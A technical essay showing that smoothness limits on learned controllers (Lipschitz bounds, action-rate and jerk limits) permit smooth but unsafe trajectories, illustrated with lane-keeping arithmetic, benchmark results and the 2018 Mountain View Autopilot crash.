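# Smooth but harmful trajectories as counterexamples to smoothness-based safety specifications

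## Smoothness limits and safe states

A smoothness limit restricts how fast a machine's actions or motion may change. Engineers set such limits for robot arms, walking robots, aircraft and automated cars, partly to spare the hardware and partly because a machine that twitches is hard to trust. A trajectory can meet these limits and still be harmful. For example, a car can stay within every limit on abrupt motion while moving at a steady rate over the lane marking and into the barrier. This is a counterexample to treating a smoothness limit as a safety requirement, which can easily follow from assuming that a car must be behaving well if its steering never jumps.

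### A car in its lane

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) down a straight lane 3.6 m wide. The car is 1.9 m wide, so it has (3.6 − 1.9)/2 = 0.85 m on each side when centered.

The *state* x consists of the quantities that, together with the actions, determine what happens next. For lane keeping, these are the sideways offset y of the car's centre from the middle of the lane, the angle between the car's heading and the lane, and the speed. The *action* u is the system's response, here the angle of the front wheels. A *controller* is the rule that turns what the system observes into an action. In machine learning it is called a policy and written π, so u = π(x). If the controller runs ten times a second, the car covers 3 m between decisions. The car's *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through.

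The *safe set* contains the states that somebody has decided to count as acceptable, and every other state is unsafe. For the car, let it be the states in which neither side is over a lane marking, that is, |y| ≤ 0.85. (This ignores the few centimetres by which a corner sticks out when the car points slightly off the lane's direction.) A *margin* h(x) turns the safe set into a number that is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. The obvious choice here is

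h(x) = 0.85 − |y|.

A centred car has a margin of 0.85 m. At an offset of 0.6 m the margin is 0.25 m, and a car 0.2 m over the line has a margin of −0.2 m. Other functions would also work, such as 0.85² − y², which always has the same sign as the margin and so describes the same safe set. For a pedestrian ahead, h could be the remaining distance minus a minimum gap.

The margin h describes only the present state. A car with 0.25 m of margin may be moving back toward the middle or toward the edge, so control engineers often add a barrier condition, which limits how fast h may shrink.

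### What jitter costs

In this field, "erratic" generally means that a controller jitters: its commands flip back and forth from one time step to the next although the state has hardly changed. Engineers now train many controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for doing the task, and these controllers often jitter.

Shamass (2026), in *ZAPS-DA*, traces one cause of jittery steering in simulated driving. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from an action. A car's inertia averages out rapid steering reversals, so jittery and smooth steering with the same average put the car in nearly the same place. The critic therefore gives them nearly the same value, and nothing in the training favours the smooth version. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*,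 emphasise oversensitivity instead. The trained controller reacts so strongly to its inputs that slight measurement noise can set off an extreme action.

Rapid control changes are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine they waste energy, wear out actuators (the motors and valves that carry out commands) and excite dynamics that the engineers' model leaves out (*DAMPER*, 2026). Passengers dislike them too. The stakes are higher in flight control, where oversensitive networks can produce oscillating commands that endanger the aircraft's stability (Li and van Kampen, 2025, *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*). So jitter can be a safety problem in its own right, and comfort is not the only reason to limit it.

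### Three limits on change

A *Lipschitz* limit applies to the controller as a function. It requires a constant L such that, for every pair of states x₁ and x₂,

‖π(x₁) − π(x₂)‖ ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The controller's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this bound holds, the definition *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses for walking robots. For example, if a lane-keeping controller responds only to offset and has L = 0.5 degrees of steering per metre, a 10 cm error in the measured offset can change the steering by at most 0.05 degrees. When the state combines metres, angles and speeds, L depends on how the engineer scales them, so its value means little unless the scaling is also given.

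A single Lipschitz constant for the whole state space cannot fit every region and may exclude the best controller, as Kwak and Hwang (2026) note in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*. A local Lipschitz condition allows each neighbourhood of states its own constant. Computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers use approximate methods.

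An *action-rate* limit applies to the commands as they come out, one time step k after another:

|u(k+1) − u(k)| ≤ δ.

The hardware often determines δ. Li and van Kampen derive theirs from rate limits on actuators or commands. If a steering motor turns the front wheels by at most 5 degrees per second and the controller runs ten times a second, δ is 0.5 degrees.

A Lipschitz constant implies an action-rate bound when the observed state changes slowly, since applying the Lipschitz inequality to two successive states gives |u(k+1) − u(k)| ≤ L ‖x(k+1) − x(k)‖. Measurement noise also changes the observed state. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2026) splits the action's rate of change into a part from real motion and a part from noise. The noise part is at most the controller's overall sensitivity times the rate at which the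 noise changes. A controller that runs smoothly in a noise-free simulation can therefore jitter on the robot.

A *jerk* limit applies to the motion and bounds the rate of change of acceleration a, in m/s³, so that |da/dt| ≤ j_max. Passengers feel jerk, and vehicle regulations cap it for some automatic steering, along with lateral acceleration. The jerk produced by a given action rate depends on speed. In the simplest geometric model of a car, lateral acceleration equals v²/ℓ times the front-wheel angle in radians, where v is the speed and ℓ the distance between the axles. With ℓ = 2.8 m and v = 30 m/s, each degree of steering produces about 5.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so turning the wheels at one degree per second produces a jerk of about 5.6 m/s³. At 10 m/s the same movement produces about 0.6 m/s³. Real tyres slip, which lowers both figures. At motorway speed the 5-degree-per-second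 motor could produce a jerk of about 28 m/s³, so a limit that suits the motor may not protect the passenger.

Jerk is also awkward to measure, because engineers usually calculate it by differentiating recorded positions three times, and each differentiation amplifies noise. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot arm had to place an orange. Mean jerk was 87.8 m/s³ under one learned controller and 46.3 m/s³ under another, over 20 runs each. The scatter across individual time steps was larger than the mean, and the difference between the two controllers was clear only after averaging within each run.

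None of these formulas includes the lane marking, so L, δ and j_max stay the same whether the car has 0.85 m of margin or none.

### How training makes a controller smooth

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty for changes in action from the reward, typically w‖u(k) − u(k−1)‖². Choosing the weight w is the hard part. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) reports tests of three weights on a simulated humanoid. At w = 0.01, the walking controller changed its actions as much as one trained with no penalty. At w = 1, it changed them by about half as much, but the humanoid no longer learned a backflip.

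CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues published in 2021, takes the penalty out of the reward and puts it into the loss, the quantity that training minimises directly. It has two terms, set out side by side with rival methods by Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*:

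λ_T · D(π(s_t), π(s_{t+1})) + λ_S · D(π(s_t), π(s̃)).

Here s_t is the state at time t, D measures the distance between two actions, and the two λs are weights. The temporal term compares the actions at successive states. The spatial term compares the action at s_t with the action at a nearby state s̃, which CAPS draws from a normal distribution centered on s_t.

Much later work varies one term or the other. Grad-CAPS (2024) penalises the difference between successive changes in the command, u(k+1) − 2u(k) + u(k−1), so a command that grows by the same amount at every step is not penalised. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, 2022) picks its nearby states according to how far the system moves in one step, so the controller can act differently further away. Kwak and Hwang count two states as neighbours if both could have followed the same preceding state.

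Ahn and colleagues drop the spatial term. They argue that when two states can both lead to the same next state, the temporal penalty pulls the action at each towards the action at that next state, and so pulls the two actions towards each other. On average, the squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. This bound covers only states that share successors, and they rely on experiments for the rest.

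All of these are penalties, so they lower the typical change but don't guarantee a limit at any particular state. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found a version of this fault in the original L2C2, which Kobayashi had designed. A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, but the method minimised an average, so it kept smoothing states that were already smooth and neglected the worst ones. Their revision gives the worst cases more weight, which helps but still doesn't guarantee a limit.

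Some network designs do give a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Spectral normalisation*, used in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. A normalised layer therefore cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. If the functions between the layers do not enlarge it either, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

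LipsNet (2023) is more flexible. It computes

K(x) · f(x) / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where f is an ordinary network, ∇f its sensitivity to the input and ε a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the sensitivity cancels it, roughly, and K(x) then sets a learned allowance that can differ from state to state. Its successor LipsNet++ (2025) adds a filter for noisy observations. SmODE, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, builds a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and damps fast ones, into the individual neurons.

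A moderate Lipschitz bound can make a policy smoother without reducing its performance much. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) reports that a network with a bound of 4 scored −157 at swinging up a pendulum, compared with −153 for an unbounded network (closer to zero is better).

### What the experiments measure

Most of these studies judge a controller by two numbers. One is the return, the total reward over an episode. The other is a smoothness score computed from the frequency spectrum of the commands:

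Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) Σ M_i f_i,

where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i, n the number of frequencies and f_s the sampling frequency. Lower is smoother. Each amplitude counts in proportion to its frequency, so a constant command, whose frequency is zero, adds nothing to the score however wrong the command may be.

Progress on this measure has been quick. Ahn and colleagues cut the score by an average of 63.2% across five simulated tasks and two training algorithms, with no loss of return. Kwak and Hwang cut it by 43.3% with one algorithm and 27.9% with another. Ahn and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, which came within 10 cm of its target and stayed there for a second in 72.2% of attempts with smoothing, compared with 8.3% without it.

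Neither paper counts safety violations. In some of the simulated walking tasks, a fall ends the episode, which lowers the return, but the tables do not show whether a low return came from a fall or from slow walking. Kobayashi and Yamanaka come a little closer to measuring safety with a four-legged robot. In their video demonstration, the robot falls under abrupt sideways commands with the unsmoothed controller and stays upright with the smoothed one, but they do not report a count of falls.

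Two driving studies from 2026 counted crashes. Shamass trained a second network to imitate a filtered version of the first network's commands, which cut steering jitter by a factor of 14 to 21. Over 150 simulated episodes, the crash rate rose from 0.11 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road from 0.02 to 0.03, though chance could easily explain both differences. But in a further comparison with three separately trained controllers, crashes rose in all three. Shamass treats the increase as real and attributes it to the filter removing some of the sharp braking that the car needs near traffic. In another simulator, where the car had to follow a vehicle ahead, failures fell from three in 150 episodes to one, which is too few to support a conclusion.

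*Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (Liang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated cars overtake two slower vehicles in a narrow lane. The paper's method, Dual-Window Smoothing (DWS), holds each action for three time steps, penalises changes between actions, and trains the critic on the same three-step window.

| Controller | Steering jitter (lower is smoother) | Collisions | Left the road |
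|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed baseline | 0.007 | 75% | 25% |
| L2C2 | 0.009 | 95% | 5% |
| SmODE | 0.007 | 100% | 0% |
| LipsNet++ | 0.012 | 55% | 25% |
| Action chunking (plans several steps at once) | 0.102 | 50% | 50% |
| DWS | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |

The smoothest controller was the safest, but among the others, smoother steering did not consistently mean fewer crashes. SmODE steered as smoothly as the baseline and crashed every time, while LipsNet++ steered less smoothly than the baseline and crashed less often. When Liang and colleagues tested the parts of DWS separately, the new training target for the critic alone reduced collisions to 10%, holding the actions reduced them to 25%, and the penalty on changes reduced them to 40%. Much of the safety gain seems to have come from better estimates of an action's consequences.

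The same paper includes a task that involves no crash, which makes it easier to see that smooth commands can still lead to a bad state. The controller splits power between a fuel cell and a battery and should keep the battery's charge near 0.5. SmODE and L2C2 had the steadiest commands of all the methods, with about half the fluctuation of the unsmoothed baseline, but the charge drifted to 0.17 under SmODE and 0.26 under L2C2. Aggressive smoothing, the explanation Liang and colleagues give, cannot fully account for the drift, because the baseline also ended at 0.22.

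## Why a limit on change cannot rule out steady drift

No smoothness limit could have ruled out the battery running down, whatever the cause. A quantity that moves slowly and steadily in the wrong direction hardly changes its motion, so it stays within any limit on change, however strict. The same mathematics can be used to calculate how long a smoothness limit does keep a car safe, which is usually a second or two.

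### Adding a polynomial

Let y(t) be the car's sideways offset at time t, and let y⁽ʲ⁾ be its j-th derivative: sideways velocity for j = 1, acceleration for j = 2 and jerk for j = 3. Suppose that a requirement depends only on derivatives of order k or higher. A jerk limit is of this kind, with k = 3. Now add to the trajectory any polynomial p(t) of degree below k. Differentiating p at least k times gives zero, so for every j ≥ k

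(y + p)⁽ʲ⁾ = y⁽ʲ⁾ + p⁽ʲ⁾ = y⁽ʲ⁾.

Either both trajectories meet the requirement or neither does.

For example, a car that stays exactly in the middle of the lane has y = 0 and meets any jerk limit. Adding p(t) = 0.1t makes the car drift sideways at 0.1 m/s. Its jerk is still zero, but it crosses the lane marking after 8.5 seconds. A real car can follow this path with its wheels straight if it points a fifth of a degree away from the lane's direction.

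The same step works for any trajectory that stays in the lane. Since |y| never exceeds 0.85 m, y + p is outside the lane once |p| exceeds 1.7 m. So if a limit of this kind permits even one safe trajectory, it also permits unsafe ones.

The polynomial's coefficients set the car's initial offset, velocity and acceleration. A jerk limit restricts none of these, so a car may start with any sideways velocity and acceleration and keep that acceleration constant.

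Limits on steering have the same gap. In the simple car model, sideways acceleration is proportional to the front-wheel angle, so an action-rate limit on steering restricts the third derivative of y. The Grad-CAPS penalty on the difference between successive changes in the command acts on the fourth derivative. Kwak and Hwang use a version that divides this difference by the hyperbolic tangent of the command's change over two steps and squares the result. A steady ramp still incurs no penalty, and a steeper ramp reduces the penalty for a wobble on top of it. For a difference of 0.1, the penalty is about 1.0 when the command rises by 0.1 over two steps and about 0.02 when it rises by 1.

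### Tightening the limit to zero

Even the strictest limit on change permits steady drift. A controller that holds the wheels straight in every state never changes its action, so it meets an action-rate limit of δ = 0. Its Lipschitz constant is also zero, because π(x₁) − π(x₂) is always zero. But its action does not depend on the car's position in the lane, so it cannot correct drift. A Lipschitz limit of zero permits only constant controllers, so it excludes every controller that corrects an error.

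Tightening the limit part of the way can make the effect of a fault worse. Suppose a controller steers back by 0.5 degrees for each metre of offset, and also steers against any heading error so that the car settles. A fault then adds a constant 0.5 degrees to every command. The difference between any two commands doesn't change, so the Lipschitz constant stays the same. The car settles where the correction cancels the fault, 1 m from the middle and 0.15 m over the marking. If the engineer halves the response to offset to make the controller smoother, the same fault holds the car 2 m from the middle.

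Something close to the constant controller has appeared in practice. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* also describes experiments with the video game Pong, in which the first side to score 21 goals wins. Networks with spectral normalisation and a Lipschitz bound of 5 lost by an average of 20.2 goals. Their measured sensitivity was only 1.14, so the design had made them much smoother than the bound required. Networks of another design, with the same bound but a measured sensitivity of 4.16, won by 17.5 goals, so the bound itself did not cause the smoother networks' losses.

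### Jitter inside the lane

A controller can also break every smoothness limit without leaving the lane. For example, it could flip the front wheels between 1 degree left and 1 degree right at each 0.1-second step, holding the first command for only half a step so that the sideways movement averages out. If the wheels turn instantly, the car's sideways acceleration alternates between about 5.6 m/s² to the left and to the right, and the car stays within 1.4 cm of the middle. But the command changes by 2 degrees per step, four times the steering motor's limit of 0.5 degrees. Even if the change in acceleration were spread over a whole step, the jerk would be about 112 m/s³. The ride would be very uncomfortable, but the car would meet the lane requirement with more than 80 cm to spare.

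Driving benchmarks provide data on both halves of this independence. In *NAVSIM* (2024), a driving system plans four seconds of motion from a recorded traffic scene, and a simulator carries out the plan so it can be scored. The comfort score is essentially a smoothness limit. *iPad* (2025), which uses these scores to train a driving system, lists the thresholds: a plan fails if its jerk exceeds 8.37 m/s³ or its sideways acceleration exceeds 4.89 m/s², among other limits.

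| Driver | Comfort | Staying on the drivable area | Avoiding at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | 100 | 57.8 | 68.0 |
| Network that receives only the car's own motion and its route | 100 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| TransFuser, a network with cameras and lidar | 100 | 92.8 | 97.7 |
| Human | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

All scores are out of 100. The human drivers have the lowest comfort score in the table and the only perfect scores for safety. A car that holds its speed and heading has no acceleration or jerk, so it gets full marks for comfort wherever it goes.

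The low safety scores in the top row do not show how often such a car would fail in ordinary driving, because the benchmark excludes most of the scenes it handled well. On the unfiltered recordings, it scored 79% overall, compared with 91% for humans. The filtering does not explain why the comfort score did not reflect any of the remaining failures.

The benchmark's second version has a case of the opposite kind. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, give the scores of eleven planners as of March 2026. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with perfect information about its surroundings, had the highest overall score. It scored 98.8 for staying on the drivable area but 87.7 for comfort, and only 36.0 on a further comfort test. That test, as *CodeWAM* (2026) explains, measures whether plans made at successive moments agree. The constant-speed car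 scored 97.1 and 60.4 on the two comfort tests and 42.8 for staying on the drivable area. (It loses a little comfort here presumably because the new version joins the plan to the car's recorded past motion, so a sudden end to braking counts against it.)

### How long a limit on change protects

A smoothness limit does give some protection if the motion starts well. With a jerk of at most J, the offset after time t satisfies

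|y(t)| ≤ |y₀| + |v₀|t + |a₀|t²/2 + Jt³/6,

where y₀, v₀ and a₀ are the sideways offset, velocity and acceleration at the start. Suppose that the car starts with no sideways velocity or acceleration and has a margin of d. It then cannot reach the marking before

t = (6d/J)^(1/3).

For d = 0.85 m and J = 5 m/s³, this is about 1.0 second, in which the car covers 30 m of road. Cutting J tenfold, to 0.5 m/s³, extends the time only to about 2.2 seconds. The jerk limit alone cannot guarantee a longer time, because a car that keeps its jerk at exactly J reaches the marking in exactly this time.

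Limits on other derivatives work the same way. In the table, each motion in the second column is in addition to those in the rows above it.

| Limit on | Motion that it leaves free | Guaranteed time from a good start | Gain in time from a tenfold tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways velocity (at most V) | Any fixed offset | d/V | 10 times |
| Sideways acceleration (at most A) | Any constant velocity | (2d/A)^(1/2) | 3.2 times |
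| Jerk (at most J) | Any constant acceleration | (6d/J)^(1/3) | 2.2 times |
| Rate of change of jerk (at most S) | Any constant jerk | (24d/S)^(1/4) | 1.8 times |

Tightening the limit helps the engineer less when the limit is on a higher derivative. Protecting the car for ten seconds would require a jerk limit of about 0.005 m/s³. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 900 m requires a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². The car would need more than three minutes to reach that acceleration under this jerk limit, so it would leave the road at the first bend.

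If the car is already moving toward the marking at 0.3 m/s, the guaranteed time for J = 5 m/s³ falls further, to 0.9 seconds. Even a jerk limit of zero would then guarantee at most 2.8 seconds.

These seconds are useful if a driver or a second controller checks the car's state and acts while the car can still turn back. Smoothness makes such a check more reliable. Over one 0.1-second step, a jerk of up to 5 m/s³ moves the car less than 1 mm from where its current offset, velocity and acceleration would take it. Over a full second, the possible difference grows to 83 cm, about the whole margin. A jerk limit makes the next few steps predictable, but the driver or second controller still has to compare the prediction with the lane.

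### Robustness to wrong inputs

A low Lipschitz constant also limits the effect of a wrong measurement, since an error of size ε changes the action by at most Lε. In the 2024 pendulum experiments, when the researchers delayed the observations by 0.1 seconds or added small errors calculated to do the most damage, the unbounded controller could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but the one with a bound of 4 could. In Pong, beating the best network with a bound of 10 took nearly twice as much random noise as beating an unbounded network, and errors of one calculated kind had to be more than ten times as large.

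A newer result turns this into a theorem about performance. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, study controllers that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Let V(s) be the total reward that a controller can expect from state s with correct observations, with later rewards counting for less. Let V_ε(s) be the same quantity when an adversary may shift every observation by up to ε. For small enough ε, they prove that

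max over s of [V(s) − V_ε(s)] ≤ αLε,

where α depends on the rewards and on how the system moves.

The theorem compares a controller's performance with noise to its performance without noise. The constant controller has L = 0 and leaves the lane in the same way in both cases, so it gets a perfect certificate that noise cannot lower its performance. This comparison leaves out the controller's error in copying the expert. Wu and colleagues note that the worst shortfall relative to the expert is αLε plus this copying error, and that a very small L can increase the error.

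The certificate can also be too loose to be informative. For controllers that choose actions at random, α is R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step and γ, which is below 1, sets how much later rewards count. The total reward cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if Lε is below 1 − γ. In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, L was 10 and ε was 0.10, so Lε was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The evidence for robustness in that experiment has to come from the measured rewards.

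The bounded controllers did earn higher rewards under noise, though by varying amounts. On a simulated humanoid, the most damaging noise that Wu and colleagues tried cut the ordinary controller's reward from 5,399 to 2,348, and the bounded one's from 5,313 to 3,548. On a one-legged hopping robot, the reward under noise was 889 for the ordinary controller and 1,094 for the bounded one, both down from more than 3,300. Random noise made little difference to either controller on the humanoid, so most of the benefit there was against noise designed to cause failure.

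Some methods use a Lipschitz limit as part of a stability guarantee, which is stronger than a bounded response to noise. *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a legged robot's controller so that any two trajectories move closer together over time, a condition called contraction. It places Lipschitz limits on the controller and on a second network that defines the distance between states, and uses both limits to calculate how fast the trajectories must converge. But contraction does not determine where the trajectories end up. The car with the constant steering fault can also satisfy it, with every trajectory converging to a line 1 m from the middle of the lane.

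### Comparing trajectories with one another

Lipschitz limits and contraction conditions compare trajectories with each other, whereas "never leave the lane" applies to each trajectory separately. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) formalized this distinction for computer security. They represent a system as the set T of all trajectories, or *traces*, that it can produce. A *trace property* P is a set of acceptable trajectories, and a system has the property if T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable systems, and a system has it if T ∈ H.

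One of their examples is the rule that users with low clearance must not be able to infer what users with high clearance have done. Nobody can tell from a single trajectory whether a system obeys this rule, because that depends on what the low-clearance users would have seen in another trajectory where the high-clearance users acted differently.

A Lipschitz limit on a controller has the same form. If each trajectory records the observations x and the actions u, the limit requires that, for every pair of trajectories and every pair of moments i and j,

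‖u_i − u′_j‖ ≤ L ‖x_i − x′_j‖.

Suppose a car steers 1 degree left at an offset of 0.30 m on one drive, and 1 degree right at 0.31 m on another. Each action might look reasonable on its own, but if the two states are otherwise the same, the steering has a sensitivity to offset of at least 200 degrees per metre.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement *k-safety* if k finite trajectories are always enough to prove a violation. The Lipschitz limit is 2-safety, while the lane requirement is 1-safety, or ordinary safety, because one recording of the car over the line proves a violation that nothing the car does later can undo. Action-rate and jerk limits are also requirements on single trajectories, so for them the gap comes entirely from the polynomial argument.

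They also prove that one can check any k-safety requirement by running k copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary safety property of the combination. To check a Lipschitz limit, one gives two copies of the controller different inputs and compares their outputs. This comparison does not use the position of the lane marking. The faulty controller passes because adding the same half-degree to both outputs does not change the difference between them.

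The constant controller proves independence because it satisfies every Lipschitz limit and still leaves the lane. The difference in form alone does not prove it, since one can rewrite any trace property as a hyperproperty by listing the systems whose trajectories all have it.

A requirement on average smoothness is weaker still. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a service whose mean response time over all its trajectories must stay below one second. No finite collection of slow responses can prove a violation, because the system may also have enough fast ones to bring the mean below one second. Similarly, no number of recorded rough journeys can prove that a car has broken a limit on its average jerk over all possible journeys.

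### The objection that nobody relies on smoothness alone

An engineer could fairly object that this argument refutes a position nobody holds. Kobayashi and Yamanaka, like Kwak and Hwang, add their smoothness penalties to the ordinary training loss for the task. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* says that the main purpose of earlier Lipschitz limits for humanoid robots was to reduce oscillation.

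*NAVSIM*, a driving benchmark, also scores comfort separately from safety. Comfort has a weight of 2 out of 12 in an average that also covers progress and time to collision, so a plan that fails only on comfort can keep 83% of its score. The benchmark multiplies that average by zero if the car leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another road user.

The objection describes research practice correctly, but a specification has to be judged by what it permits. Clarkson and Schneider treat a policy as the set of systems it allows. Suppose a specification consists of a smoothness limit S and other requirements R. The drifting trajectory y + p meets S whenever y does, so only R can exclude it. Any argument that the car will not drift therefore has to rest on R alone.

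In the training methods, R is usually a reward, which does not rule out any behavior. Training optimizes the average reward, and a controller that drifts out of its lane in one scene in a thousand can still have a high average. The dangers of jitter are a good reason to add a smoothness term, but a controller with smooth actions is not necessarily safe.

Even an explicit lane criterion may penalise steady drift only lightly. *CodeWAM* reports that, by default, a plan fails the lane-keeping test in the second version of NAVSIM if it stays more than 0.5 m from the centreline of its route for 2 seconds outside intersections. In the scoring that Cao and colleagues describe, this test has a weight of 2 out of 16, the same as each of the two comfort tests. The heavier penalties are for collisions, running red lights, entering oncoming lanes and leaving the drivable area. A plan that drifts smoothly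 into an empty neighbouring lane for the same direction of travel therefore loses one eighth of its score if it fails the lane-keeping test.

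## Gradual lane departure

A car can leave its lane with no jerk by drifting at a steady rate or by going straight where the lane bends. Both cases are simple enough to work out by hand. Real departures are more complicated, but the log from a fatal crash in California in 2018 shows a car leaving its lane while steering about as gently as in an ordinary lane change.

### Half a degree off

A car at speed v whose heading is off by an angle θ moves sideways at v sin θ. At 30 m/s, an error of 0.5 degrees moves the car sideways at 0.26 m/s, so it crosses the 0.85 m margin in about 3.2 seconds. As in the slower drift at 0.1 m/s, the wheels stay straight and the jerk is zero.

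| Heading error | Sideways speed at 30 m/s | Time to the marking | Road covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.05 m/s | 16 s | 487 m |
| 0.2° | 0.10 m/s | 8.1 s | 244 m |
| 0.5° | 0.26 m/s | 3.2 s | 97 m |
| 1° | 0.52 m/s | 1.6 s | 49 m |
| 2° | 1.05 m/s | 0.8 s | 24 m |

Slowing down gives the car more time before it reaches the lane marking but doesn't change how far it travels along the lane first. That distance is d/tan θ, where d is the lateral margin and θ is the angle between the car's heading and the marking.

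A car that starts out centred and parallel to the lane must turn a little to acquire the heading error, but this turn can be very gentle. UN rules for some automatic steering cap lateral acceleration at 3 m/s² and lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, at 5 m/s³. Suppose the car builds up lateral acceleration at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 1.1 m/s², then reduces it to zero at the same rate. After 0.46 seconds, the car points half a degree away from the lane direction, has moved 6 cm sideways, and has turned its front wheels by no more than 0.2 degrees. It reaches the marking about 3 seconds later.

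The same movement in the opposite direction would cancel the drift, again within 6 cm. The controller could therefore wait until 3.0 seconds into the drift to correct it and still keep the car in its lane without exceeding either cap, but neither cap requires a correction.

### Straight on in a curve

Now suppose that the lane bends with a radius R of 1,000 m and the car carries on in a straight line. After s metres, the middle of the lane has curved away by about s²/(2R). Setting this equal to 0.85 m gives

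s = √(2 × 1,000 × 0.85) ≈ 41 m,

which takes the car 1.4 seconds. It crosses the outer marking at 1.2 m/s, nearly five times the sideways speed of the half-degree drift, because the gap between its path and the lane widens faster and faster. A gentler bend helps less than one might expect. With a radius of 4,000 m, the car still crosses after 82 m, or 2.7 seconds.

To follow the bend, the car would need a lateral acceleration of 0.9 m/s², which it cannot reach without some jerk. A score based on jerk would therefore rank the car that leaves the road above the car that stays on it.

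There is also less time to correct the car's path. A correction that respects both caps must begin within about 0.9 seconds of the start of the bend, or the car will cross the marking before the steering can bring it back.

### The crash at Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined cruise control, which held a set speed or following distance, with Autosteer, which steered using the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. The driver was supposed to supervise both at all times. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators recovered the car's log, gives the fullest account of the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

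The car was in a carpool lane, and an exit lane split off to the left. The two lanes were separated by a *gore*, a triangle of pavement bounded by white lines and not meant for traffic. The gore began about 192 m before the end of a concrete barrier, where it was 5.3 m wide. A crash attenuator, a large cushion that absorbs impact energy, stood in front of the barrier.

The log has one reading per second. The table gives the readings in metric units, along with the change in lateral acceleration from one reading to the next, which is the average jerk over that second. Positive accelerations are to the left.

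| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to attenuator | Steering wheel | Lateral acceleration | Average lateral jerk since last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | 28.7 m/s | 228 m | 0.3° left | 0.10 m/s² | 0.05 m/s³ |
| 6.9 s | 28.7 m/s | 199 m | 1.6° left | 0.25 m/s² | 0.15 m/s³ |
| 5.9 s | 28.6 m/s | 171 m | 5.6° left | 1.20 m/s² | 0.95 m/s³ |
| 4.9 s | 28.2 m/s | 142 m | 0.8° left | 0.05 m/s² | −1.15 m/s³ |
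| 3.9 s | 27.7 m/s | 114 m | 0.3° right | −0.05 m/s² | −0.10 m/s³ |
| 2.9 s | 27.9 m/s | 86 m | 1.1° right | −0.26 m/s² | −0.21 m/s³ |
| 1.9 s | 29.2 m/s | 58 m | 1.0° right | −0.30 m/s² | −0.05 m/s³ |
| 0.9 s | 30.6 m/s | 28 m | 3.8° left | 0.35 m/s² | 0.66 m/s³ |
| Impact | 31.7 m/s | 0 m | – | – | – |

At first the Tesla was following about 25 m behind a sedan. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph (33.5 m/s), but the sedan was holding the Tesla to about 65 mph. 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, toward the gore. The front wheels turn much less than the steering wheel. In the simple car model, the recorded acceleration corresponds to about a quarter of a degree at the wheels.

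Two seconds later, the car was roughly in the middle of the gore. The sedan had stayed in the carpool lane, so the cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating the car from 61.9 mph toward the set speed of 75 mph. The car hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph, with 31% more kinetic energy than at 61.9 mph. The forward collision warning gave no alert and the automatic emergency brakes did not come on. The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital that afternoon.

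Steady braking at about 3.4 m/s² from the moment the cruise control began to accelerate would have stopped the car just before the attenuator, without any abrupt maneuver. Braking that began two seconds later would have needed about 7.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

### How smooth the recorded motion was

The highest lateral acceleration in the log is 0.122 g, or 1.2 m/s², below the cap of 3 m/s². The largest average jerk between readings is about 1.1 m/s³, below the cap of 5 m/s³. These caps come from UN rules that did not apply to a car sold in the United States, so they are used here only for comparison. The car also sped up gently, at no more than about 1.4 m/s² between readings.

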